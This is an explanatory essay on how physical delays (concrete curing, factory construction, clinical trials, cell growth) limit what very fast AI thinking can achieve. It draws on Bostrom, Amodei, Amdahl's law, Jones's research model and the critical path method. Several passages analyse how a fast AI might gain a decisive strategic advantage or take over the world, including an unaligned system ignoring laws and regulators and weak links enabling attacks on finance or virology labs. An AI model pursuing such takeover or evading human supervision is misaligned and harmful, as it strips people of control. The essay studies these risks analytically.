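# How far the physical world limits what very fast thinking can achieve

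## What does it mean for fast thinking to wait on the physical world?

Computer programs can in principle think much faster than people, but concrete sets, cell cultures grow and cargo ships sail at the same speed whoever is doing the thinking. People who write about advanced AI disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would soon hold overwhelming power, and others that it would spend most of its time waiting for physical processes such as deliveries.

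A speed-up factor is how many times faster something runs than it did before. A mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 gets through 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day. If a factory takes eight months to build, the same mind gets through about 670 years of thought before the factory opens.

These figures measure how much thinking a program could do while the factory is built. The program doesn't have to spend 670 years waiting, since it can work on something else or stop running until the factory opens. One factory also may not offer 670 years' worth of useful things to think about. A firm that put 1,000 engineers on the plans for eight months would get roughly the same amount of thought, though not as one continuous chain, and once the useful planning ran out, more thought wouldn't speed up construction.

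### Latency and throughput

Latency is the calendar time between starting a process and getting its first result. Throughput is how much the process delivers per unit of time once it is running. If a baker whose loaves need 40 minutes in the oven goes from one oven to ten, each holding one loaf, throughput rises tenfold, but the first loaf still takes 40 minutes.

A thousand copies of an engineering program do a thousand times as much thinking per day as one copy, provided there are computers to run them on. If each copy also runs 1,000 times faster than a person, together they do a million person-days of thinking every day. But if they need a concrete slab, they still have to wait for it to harden. Builders conventionally judge concrete by its strength 28 days after pouring, because the cement goes on reacting with water for weeks. Thinking faster while the slab hardens doesn't speed up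 that reaction. Given enough cement, the programs could have a thousand slabs poured at once, but all of them would still take 28 days.

Fast thinkers can look for another process. Precast yards already heat concrete with steam to get usable strength within about a day, and rapid-hardening cements exist. The 28-day wait is therefore specific to one method of making concrete, and a better method can shorten it. Much of the disagreement is about what share of physical delays could be shortened in this way.

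### Speed superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a very fast mind a speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, paraphrases the definition as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The definition doesn't require the system to be wiser than a person. Bostrom writes that the material world seems slowed down to such a mind.

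Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), published five years before the book of the same title, suggested that human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. If so, faster brains should speed up nearly everything. This is consistent with the picture of a slowed-down world, because brain power may well be the bottleneck (the input that limits the result however plentiful the others are) at human speed and stop being the bottleneck somewhere on the way to a thousand times human speed. Past that point, further speed adds little until the new bottleneck is eased.

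Very fast thinking has to wait on people as well as on physical processes. Anders Sandberg (2018), in a paper on computational speed-ups, describes "cybernetic gaps" between the speed of computation and the speed of control, and "ethical gaps" between computation and the human world that is supposed to set its goals. Slowness outside the computer is therefore only partly reassuring to anyone worried about fast machines, because it delays the people who are meant to supervise a machine's projects as well as the projects themselves.

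Bostrom's book also introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what a fast thinker might win. It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". An AI system could cause a catastrophe without ever holding such an advantage, for example by destroying civilization and itself in the same attack. What counts as decisive also depends on the holder's situation. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So no particular building speed is fast enough or too slow in itself, and a leader whose factories take years could still win if everybody else's take longer.

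### Amodei's five factors

In October 2024 the head of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, tried to list what holds fast thinking back. He imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His phrase for the whole is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The speed is less speculative than the rest, because he took it from the systems of the day, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. At these lower speeds the waits are shorter than in the thousandfold case, though still long:

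| Calendar wait | Thought at 10× | Thought at 100× | Thought at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| Concrete, 28 days | 9 months | 7.7 years | 77 years |
| Factory build, eight months | 6.7 years | 67 years | 670 years |

One of the two extreme views Amodei rejects is that such a country would transform the world within seconds or days, solving every scientific and engineering problem almost at once. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that thought alone is enough "thinkism". Even people who expect superintelligence to be lethal don't hold this view in full. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, grants that minds thinking a thousand times faster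 than humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of shortfall, Amdahl's law. The page then argues that the constraint is a lot weaker than it seems.

At the opposite extreme, Amodei finds it just as implausible that real-world data and social factors already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking what runs short when there is plenty of it, and he names five things.

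The first limit Amodei lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to make, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can start the next. A large project such as curing cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time that no amount of intelligence can reduce. The second limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

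Intrinsic complexity is another limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so enormous improvements in computing extend forecasts only slightly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Cutting the initial error by a factor of 1,000 adds about ten days of useful prediction, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, and cutting it by a factor of a million adds about twenty.

The fourth factor is constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical-trial rules, habits and the behavior of governments. Unlike the other factors, these constraints bind only a system that respects them. Amodei makes this point too, writing that an aligned AI (one that shares its makers' goals) would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". So anyone who counts slow regulators as a safeguard against a machine seizing power has to explain why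 the machine would wait for them.

Physical laws are the last limit on the list. They are absolute, but technology is still far from reaching some of them. Amodei mentions the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay estimated that an Nvidia chip then in wide use used about ten million times that minimum per operation, and thought the figure was a little high. For the next few decades, the pace of experiments and construction looks like the tighter limit.

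### How far intelligence gets around the limits

Amodei expects the other factors on his list to limit intelligence heavily at first. Over time, he expects intelligence to increasingly "route around" them, without ever eliminating them completely. For example, researchers might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help redesign the clinical-trial system. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

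He thinks powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, speeding up the whole field tenfold. His best evidence that a shortage of thinking has held biology back is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realize they could repurpose it, and slow experiments don't explain most of that delay.

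Amodei is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. The speedups are similar, 100-fold in the first case and 100- to 200-fold in the second, so the difference in his views only makes sense in terms of latency. He thinks that experiments and hardware design have a delay that nobody can remove, and that researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times. If *n* experiments must follow one another and each takes time *L*, the project lasts at least *n* × *L*. Five steps of eight months take 40 months, which is well under ten years but too long for one, however many experiments run in parallel at each step.

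Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disputes Amodei's estimate that a drug could get through trials in about a year. Better drug candidates raise the odds that a trial succeeds, but the trial still has to recruit, say, 1,000 patients across 10 sites and ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states. Amodei's partial reply is that drugs with large effects need smaller trials. In a simple comparison of averages, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter of the patients. A smaller trial shortens recruitment but not the time a disease takes to run its course. For drugs against ageing, he concedes that this takes decades, unless researchers find an earlier sign that the drug is working.

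The LessWrong commenters think Amodei is far too cautious. One objects that he seems to assume AI systems will stay only a bit smarter than the best humans, and perhaps 100 times faster, for the whole 5 to 10 years. Another asks how anyone can be confident that there are no ways around a bottleneck when the effort going into it would be many times what civilization has ever spent on a single topic. That is a fair question about any one bottleneck, but it's weaker against all of them together, because a project finishes only when its slowest necessary step does. A further complaint, which seems right, is that Amodei's numbers are about medicine, and his essay doesn't project how fast energy or industrial production would grow if people let things go as fast as possible. A power struggle would depend much more on that growth than on drug approvals.

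Amodei's 2026 essays change his emphasis more than his framework. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, describes AI systems operating "hundreds of times faster than humans", up from his earlier range of 10 to 100 times. In the same passage, the country of geniuses takes only ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, so neither figure deserves much weight.

The larger shift is in Amodei's view of AI that improves AI. In 2024 he expected this to happen but to matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit the results. By September 2026 he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build its successors. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the older one was about science outside AI. He still gives 5 to 10 years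 for curing most major diseases, although he now counts from the present and not, as in 2024, from the arrival of powerful AI. This fits the five factors, which would lead one to expect software to speed up while medicine keeps roughly its old schedule. The fit is weak evidence, though, as he may just be repeating a familiar number.

Amodei has become more specific about the human constraints. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and that AI will jam that system unless regulators reform it. He also expects simulation or analysis to replace many of the slow steps soon. But he wants more constraints on AI development itself, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 2026, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

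### Three questions that often run together

"The physical world will slow it down" can be an answer to at least three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Waiting on the physical world can mean a delay before the first result or a limit on how fast output grows afterwards. The longest chain of steps that must happen one after another determines the first delay, or latency. The speed of growth can be measured by the doubling time, which is how long output takes to double. The research group Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the case where automated factories build more and better automated factories at an accelerating rate. A long first wait is compatible with very fast growth afterwards. Suppose one automated industry delivers its first output after 12 months and then doubles every 6 months, while another of the same initial size starts after 3 months and doubles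 every 24. The late starter draws level in month 15. By the end of the third year, it has grown sixteenfold and the other by a factor of about 2.6. These numbers are invented, but the point does not depend on their exact values. Showing that the first factory must take a year would therefore tell us very little about output in the third year.

Neither latency nor doubling time settles whether a rival gains from the wait. Amodei holds that experiments and hardware have delays nobody can remove. He also wrote in January 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, that a country of geniuses would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world. These views are consistent because taking over requires being sufficiently ahead of everyone else, and everyone else faces the same delays. Two rivals who each need a year to build the same factory keep whatever gap they started with. The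 year helps the one behind only if it can use the time to catch up by a quicker route or to stop the other from finishing.

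## How much faster does a project go if only the thinking speeds up?

Suppose a ten-month project consists of nine months of thinking, such as design and calculation, followed by a one-month physical test that nobody can speed up. If the thinking runs a thousand times faster, the nine months shrink to under seven hours. The test still takes a month, so the whole project runs only about ten times faster.

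To get the general rule, call the original length of the project 1 and let *f* be the share of it that goes on thinking. If thinking speeds up by a factor of *s*, that share now takes *f*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The new length is the sum of the two, so the speed-up factor for the whole project is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project for three values of *f*.

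| Share of the time that is thinking | Thinking 10× faster | 100× | 1,000× | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking takes up 90 percent of a project's time at human speed, going from 100 to 1,000 times that speed makes the project less than a tenth faster. At 1,000 times human speed, raising thinking's share from 90 to 99 percent makes the project about nine times faster again. Once thinking is already fast, shrinking the physical part therefore helps far more than speeding up thinking further.

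The formula assumes that thinking and physical work never happen at the same time. If engineers draw up the wiring plans while the concrete sets, finishing the plans sooner doesn't shorten the project. So *f* should count only the thinking on the project's critical path, which is its longest chain of dependent steps. A firm whose staff spend 90 percent of their hours at desks may have an *f* much lower than 0.9.

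### Amdahl's paper and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law began as an argument about computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, doubted that wiring many processors together would make computers much faster. He reported that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing work were "housekeeping" (data management), and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to happen in sequence, so extra processors couldn't share it. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve the housekeeping, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. Halving it would leave 20 percent of the original work and limit the speedup to 5 times, while cutting it to a third would leave about 13 percent and limit the speedup to 7.5 times. This is roughly how he reached his limit of "five to seven times". His paper contains no equations, and the formula came later.

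Amdahl was less pessimistic about bottlenecks than many people who now cite him. He remarked that engineers had overcome one after another, although it was always hard to predict how they would overcome the current one. If it were easy, they would already have done it. He also treated the sequential share as something a designer could reduce, within limits.

The best-known reply came from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research center. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described three programs run on a machine with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their work was sequential. Amdahl's formula limits such programs to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times, but Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

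The programs sped up more than the formula predicted because the problems had grown. Scientists who get a bigger machine usually run a finer simulation in the same time rather than the old one in less time, and the processors can share nearly all of the added work. Gustafson held the running time fixed and calculated how much more work got done. If *f* is now the share of time measured on the faster system, the amount of work grows by a factor of (1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*, which rises with *s* without limit.

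For the ten-month project, that means keeping the schedule and putting 9,000 months' worth of thought into preparing a single test. By Gustafson's measure, the team does 900 times as much work as before. The value of that work depends on how much the extra thought improves the result. A finer grid reliably improves a simulation of airflow, but much of the 9,000 months might repeat earlier thinking. The first test result also arrives no sooner. Gustafson's law describes how much a fast thinker can do within a given wait, while Amdahl's describes how much the wait shrinks. A much better product after the same ten months could still be decisive in a race.

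### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Real projects have more than two parts, and more money or more people can sometimes speed up the slow ones. The economist Benjamin Jones allows for this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which models research as a large set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. "Machines" includes AI, microscopes, particle accelerators and everything else in a laboratory that isn't a person.

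The effect of AI then depends on how many of the tasks machines do, how productive they are at them, and a parameter called theta (θ) that sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If task 1 has weight *w*₁ and output *r*₁, and so on, the rate of progress is proportional to

(*w*₁*r*₁^θ + *w*₂*r*₂^θ + …)^(1/θ)

This is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. When θ = 1, it is the ordinary average, so improving one task can raise the total without limit. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more until, at minus infinity, only the weakest one matters.

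When θ = −1, the expression becomes the weighted harmonic mean, 1 / (*w*₁/*r*₁ + *w*₂/*r*₂ + …). Suppose a project has two tasks that both start at speed 1. If thinking, with weight *f*, speeds up to *s* and the other task, with weight 1 − *f*, stays at speed 1, the result is 1 / (*f*/*s* + (1 − *f*)), which is Amdahl's law again.

Jones uses θ = −1 to work out what infinitely productive machines would achieve. American and OECD statistics put about two-thirds of research spending into labor, so he takes the machine share to be one-third. If every task that machines do now became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times faster. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the limit drops to 1.44. The limits rise sharply once AI takes over work that people do now:

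| What becomes infinitely productive | Limit in the model | Limit under plain Amdahl |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks, plus 25% of human research tasks | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks, plus 90% of human research tasks | 225 | 15 |

The model's limits are the squares of those from Amdahl's law because the laboratory can move its budget. When machine tasks become free, a third of the total burden disappears, and research runs 1.5 times faster by Amdahl's law. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it saves to the remaining tasks. This raises the funding for each by half and speeds up research by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25.

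The second factor applies only where spending more money speeds up a step, which it doesn't when the step is waiting for a tumor to respond. For a series of fixed waits like that, the right-hand column is the better guide.

In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than its speed. To make research ten times faster at θ = −1, AI must take over at least roughly half of what human researchers do, and at that threshold it would have to be infinitely productive. If it takes over 60 percent, machines need to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 percent ten times is enough. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses" and concludes that if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even an unlimited number of these geniuses wouldn't speed research up tenfold.

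### How good is the evidence for strong bottlenecks?

The limits are very sensitive to θ. If AI takes over 90 percent of human research tasks, the limit under Jones's formula would rise from 225 to 3,375 with θ at −½, and fall to about 58 with θ at −2.

Jones bases the value of −1 on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. It covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found θ below zero in apparently all of them, with a median of about −1. He says in a footnote that the estimates come from differences in the people doing the research, not in the machines, but he thinks the same principles apply. Perhaps they do, but no human team has ever varied in ability by a factor of a thousand, and how far one strong researcher makes up for a weaker one is poor evidence about how far a million artificial researchers make up for a shortage of telescopes.

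His other evidence does involve machines. He writes that it would take him a lifetime to invert by hand a matrix that his computer inverts in a minute, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the human eye almost without limit, with similarly modest results for science as a whole. These examples rule out the ordinary average, but they don't single out −1, because the tasks may just have been a small part of research. If matrix inversion had a weight of 5 percent and became 30 million times faster, then even at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling, research would speed up less than 2.5 times.

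Economists have more data on the economy as a whole. Charles Jones (no relation to the model above) and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, call the slow tasks "weak links". In a paper still marked preliminary, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if some part of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If that part earns a share *s* of national income, output grows by a factor of

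(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily other tasks can stand in for a scarce one. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to θ = −1.

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by 18 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple.

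They prefer a low value partly because earlier estimates of how easily machines replace labor averaged 0.3 in one survey. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Their most telling evidence is that the share of income American businesses pay for computing has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have bought so much of it that the share rose. This is better evidence than the study of research teams because it covers an enormous improvement in a machine that processes information. However, the statistics date from 2024 and miss most of the recent spending on AI.

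The same paper simulates growth over time. If AI continues historical patterns, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote 19 percent after 40 years, apparently from an earlier draft, so the exact figure deserves little weight. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030. In the version of this scenario where every task can eventually be automated, the model's incomes become infinite around 2060.

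Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario in the paper it discusses reaches only 13 percent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent, believing that automation will come earlier than the scenario allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how much weight economists give to weak links.

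GDP is a poor measure of what a fast thinker seeking power could do. It includes kindergarten teaching, nursing and professional sports, which Jones and Tonetti list among the jobs that people will probably keep doing for decades. A group that wanted to build many drones could ignore all of these. It would be limited by the weak links in its own supply chain, which might be easier or harder to automate than the average job.

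An attacker may need to complete only one step, so Amdahl's law may not limit destruction as it limits work in which every step has to be finished. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Since a chain fails when one link does, a system that is superhuman only at software could do great damage by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

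### Does the slow part stay the same size?

All these calculations take the division between fast and slow work as given, but people measure that division under present methods, which they chose when thinking was slow. Suppose a project consists of ten months of thinking and ten tests of one month each. By Amdahl's law, speeding up only the thinking can't make the project more than twice as fast. But if a much better thinker could learn as much from two well-chosen tests, the project would take little more than two months, which is almost ten times faster. The formula would still be correct for the new project, but applying it to the original one wouldn't have predicted this speedup.

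It is harder to say whether better reasoning can replace experiments to that extent. The estimated speedup depends heavily on this assumption, and models differ on it. Agrawal and colleagues split science into four stages (finding questions, ideas and designs, and then testing) and multiply the stages' productivities together, so doubling any one of them doubles the output and there is no Amdahl ceiling. That makes sense if better questions mean fewer wasted tests, but not if every discovery needs the same ten tests.

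The slow share of the work can also grow. Jones notes that new tools often create new human tasks. In particle physics, computers took over enormous calculations, but people still do much of the important work.

The same point was at issue in a 2025 dispute about AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, estimated that people working without AI help would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. It then divided that time by speed-up factors that rise from 5 to 25, 250 and finally 2,000. One skeptic replied that this was a bet against Amdahl's law. Research can go 2,000 times faster only if at most 0.05 percent of the original work stays at its old pace, and AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and much else. He imagined it as 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent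 of the workload. If AI is no help with ten of them, at least 1 percent of the work stays at its old pace, so research can't go more than 100 times faster.

The forecasters had already answered a simpler version of this question. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if it ran them no faster than people do. The skeptic thought this answer was inadequate, because some of the 200 activities can't make up for others.

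A stronger reply was that the forecast defines its "superhuman AI researcher" as at least as good as the best human at practically everything AI research requires, and about 30 times faster. The ten awkward activities would therefore speed up by the same factor, even if the AI were no better at them than a person. Any remaining ceiling would have to come from outside the AI's own work, above all from the supply of computing power for experiments.

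The skeptic accepted this. He had read "AI researcher" as a job title, not as everyone whose work goes into a new model. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would hold research back once such a system existed, and said he might instead raise his estimate of how long one would take to build. He still found the largest speedups hard to believe, though he admitted his intuition might be wrong. He wanted to know whether they were possible if the supply of computing power, data and human experts stayed roughly constant.

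He was right to concede the point, but it has little bearing on factories. It concerns what happens when a machine can do every task that a person does, and concrete takes just as long to set whether a person or a machine does the building.

### Three imaginary companies

One of the people who corrected the skeptic also devised a thought experiment to estimate how tightly computing power would limit AI research. It compares three companies that use the same total amount of computing:

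| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800, of median quality | 4,000, of mixed quality | 200,000, as good as the world's 100 best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with staff who think 50 times faster and so do 50 years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff are slower than NormalCorp's by a similar factor, so they get only a week of work done. Most people feel that SlowCorp would achieve very little in that week, and the thought experiment's proposer guesses that NormalCorp would match it in a tenth of a year or less. He argues that speeding staff up should help about as much as slowing them down hurts, unless speed happens to stop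 mattering beyond the present human level. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

Some critics of the comparison argued that SlowCorp may look hopeless only because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. In their view, 800 people who suddenly received half a billion chips would not know what to do with them. Companies that had always had that ratio would have automated far more of their experiments. Others replied that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so the number of large experiments could be the limit. Another commenter warned that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one.

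The argument's proposer guesses that these researchers, who are 50 times faster, 50 times more numerous and better at their jobs, would speed research up by a factor of only 20. Amdahl's law would give that result if between 3 and 5 percent of the original work did not speed up.

The comparison doesn't carry over directly to construction. It treats faster thinking as extra years, and in 50 years a builder could pour and cure more than 600 concrete slabs, one after another. Only one year actually passes, which is enough time for 13. The proposer saw a version of this problem and told readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp gets from having decades to run one long computation. That correction is modest for AI research, but most of the disagreement about factories is over waits of this kind.

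### How much rests on one guessed share

Nobody seems to have measured *f* carefully for physical industries. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy guesses that intelligence and routine mathematical labor make up 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. In commercial aviation, he thinks AI could address perhaps 30 percent. The rest is building prototypes, flying thousands of hours of tests, persuading regulators, setting up production lines, retraining pilots and replacing fleets. Even perfect AI would then make progress in aviation only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, times faster.

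A moderate error in the 30 percent figure does not change the limit much. If the true figure were 20 percent, the limit would be 1.25, and at 40 percent it would be 1.7. In mathematics the same kind of error matters far more, because moving from 90 to 95 percent doubles the limit from 10 to 20. Estimates of modest speed-ups are therefore more reliable than estimates of huge ones, as long as the slow steps themselves stay the same.

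Duraisamy admits that a breakthrough could change the proportions, but he still says that "under no circumstances" will aviation go ten times faster. That would require the slow 70 percent to shrink at least sevenfold, which looks out of reach for an airline industry that has to satisfy its regulators and wear out the planes it already owns. But several items on his list apply to commercial aviation rather than to all aircraft. A government that wanted a new military drone quickly could skip airline certification, and it would not have to retrain cockpit pilots or wait for an airline to retire its old fleet. It would still have to build prototypes, test them and set up a production line. The 30 percent is a guess about commercial aviation, and the share would be different for a builder with different goals.

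## Which steps of a physical project set its minimum length?

Listing each step, how long it takes and which steps must come first gives a better estimate than a single guess at the slow share of a whole industry, because that guess leaves out the order of the work.

Suppose a firm is building a small factory. Design takes 6 months. Builders then lay the foundations (3 months) and put up the shell (4 months), while a supplier makes and delivers the equipment (14 months). Once the building and the equipment are both ready, installation takes 3 months. Commissioning, which means testing the plant and bringing it up to normal output, takes another 3 months.

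These steps add up to 33 months, but the factory takes only 26 because the site work is done while the firm waits for its equipment. The critical path, or longest chain of dependent steps, runs through design (6 months), delivery (14), installation (3) and commissioning (3).

If a very fast thinker finishes the design instantly, the factory takes 20 months. If the supplier also halves the delivery time to 7 months, the total falls to 13. The foundations and shell also take 7 months, so both chains are now critical. Getting the equipment a month earlier would save no time, because the building would not be ready for it. To finish sooner, the project would have to shorten both chains, or shorten installation and commissioning.

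### The critical path method

Engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand turned this kind of reasoning into a standard technique. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates its beginnings to December 1956. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) sets out the method, which starts with a diagram of which jobs must precede which. A computer works forward through the diagram to find the earliest month each job can start, which is when the last of the jobs it depends on finishes. Installation, for example, can start at month 20, the later of 6 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 14. The computer then works backward from the end to find the latest month each job can start without delaying the whole project. The gap between a job's earliest and latest start is its float.

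| Step | Length (months) | Earliest start | Latest start | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foundations | 3 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Shell | 4 | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Equipment delivery | 14 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Installation | 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Commissioning | 3 | 23 | 23 | 0 |

Jobs with no float are critical, and a month's delay in any of them delays the factory by a month. The foundations and the shell share 7 months of float, so if the foundations use it up, the shell has none left.

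The diagram can also show ways to save time without speeding up any step. If the firm knows after 2 months of design which equipment it wants, it can place the order then and finish the drawings during the wait. The factory would then take 22 months.

In real projects, few jobs are critical. Kelley and Walker first tested the critical path method on a $10 million chemical plant, which they broke down into 393 construction jobs and 156 deliveries and design deadlines. About 10 percent of the jobs turned out to be critical. Only seven deliveries were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had missed three of them. Speeding up the other 90 percent of the jobs would have cost a lot of money without opening the plant any sooner.

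### Crashing a schedule, and Brooks's law

Crashing a step means paying to shorten it. In Kelley and Walker's model, each job has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, which no amount of money can shorten. The computer searches for the cheapest way to shorten the whole project by a given amount.

The price per month saved climbs as the schedule shrinks. Suppose that in the 26-month plan the supplier charges $1 million for each month it takes off delivery, the site contractor charges $500,000 for each month it saves, and shortening installation costs $2 million a month. The first 7 months saved cost $1 million each. After that both chains are critical, so saving another month means paying both the supplier and the contractor, for a total of $1.5 million. Once the supplier can go no faster, only shortening installation saves time, at $2 million a month.

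Early time savings can be very cheap, though. For the DuPont plant, the computer calculated a schedule two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and one four months shorter for 1 percent more in direct costs. DuPont didn't use either of the shorter schedules, and Kelley and Walker thought the first two months might just reflect padding or rough estimates in the official one. They also observed that a manager who had to save four months without such a diagram would probably rush everything, at many times the price.

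Space and labor also limit crashing. Ten workers can't do a job in half the time if only five of them fit in the room. In one case Kelley and Walker describe, the ideal schedule required 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 made the critical path about 20 percent longer.

Adding people can even slow a project down. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this rule, known as Brooks's law, was an outrageous oversimplification. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. A larger team also needs more coordination, because 10 people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other and 20 people form 190.

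Copies of one AI program would avoid part of this, since a new copy can start with everything the others have learned. They would still have to divide up the work, and their shared knowledge wouldn't relieve physical crowding on a building site.

### Physical minimums and present technique

The 14 months for equipment could come from any of the four kinds of delay: physical and chemical minimums, such as a chemical process that nobody can speed up; limits of present technique, such as an outdated production method; queues for scarce goods; and decisions, permits and rework. Fast thinking affects each kind differently.

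Cell growth is probably the clearest case of a physical minimum. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, while the hamster cells used to make many protein drugs take around a day. Multiplying a culture a billionfold takes 30 doublings, which is 10 hours for the bacteria and a month for the hamster cells. More thought doesn't make a hamster cell divide much faster. Someone might think of making the same protein in bacteria instead, although bacteria can't make every such protein properly.

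Most of the other usual examples combine a physical minimum with delays that can be shortened. Shanghai to Los Angeles is roughly 5,700 nautical miles, which takes a container ship about 15 days at 16 knots. At 24 knots it would take 10 days, with a much larger fuel bill, and a cargo plane needs less than a day. An advanced computer chip typically spends around three months in the factory and goes through more than a thousand processing steps, but the wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) spend much of that time waiting for a free machine. Chipmakers can move a few priority wafers ahead of the rest, but they can't speed up every wafer this way.

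The 28 days for concrete are a mixture too. In 1959 an engineer asked James Kelley whether the cost of a job really rises smoothly as its duration falls. Kelley said it doesn't for concrete, because a builder chooses either the ordinary kind or the quick-setting kind, with nothing in between. Better techniques often come in jumps like this, and money doesn't help until somebody has developed one.

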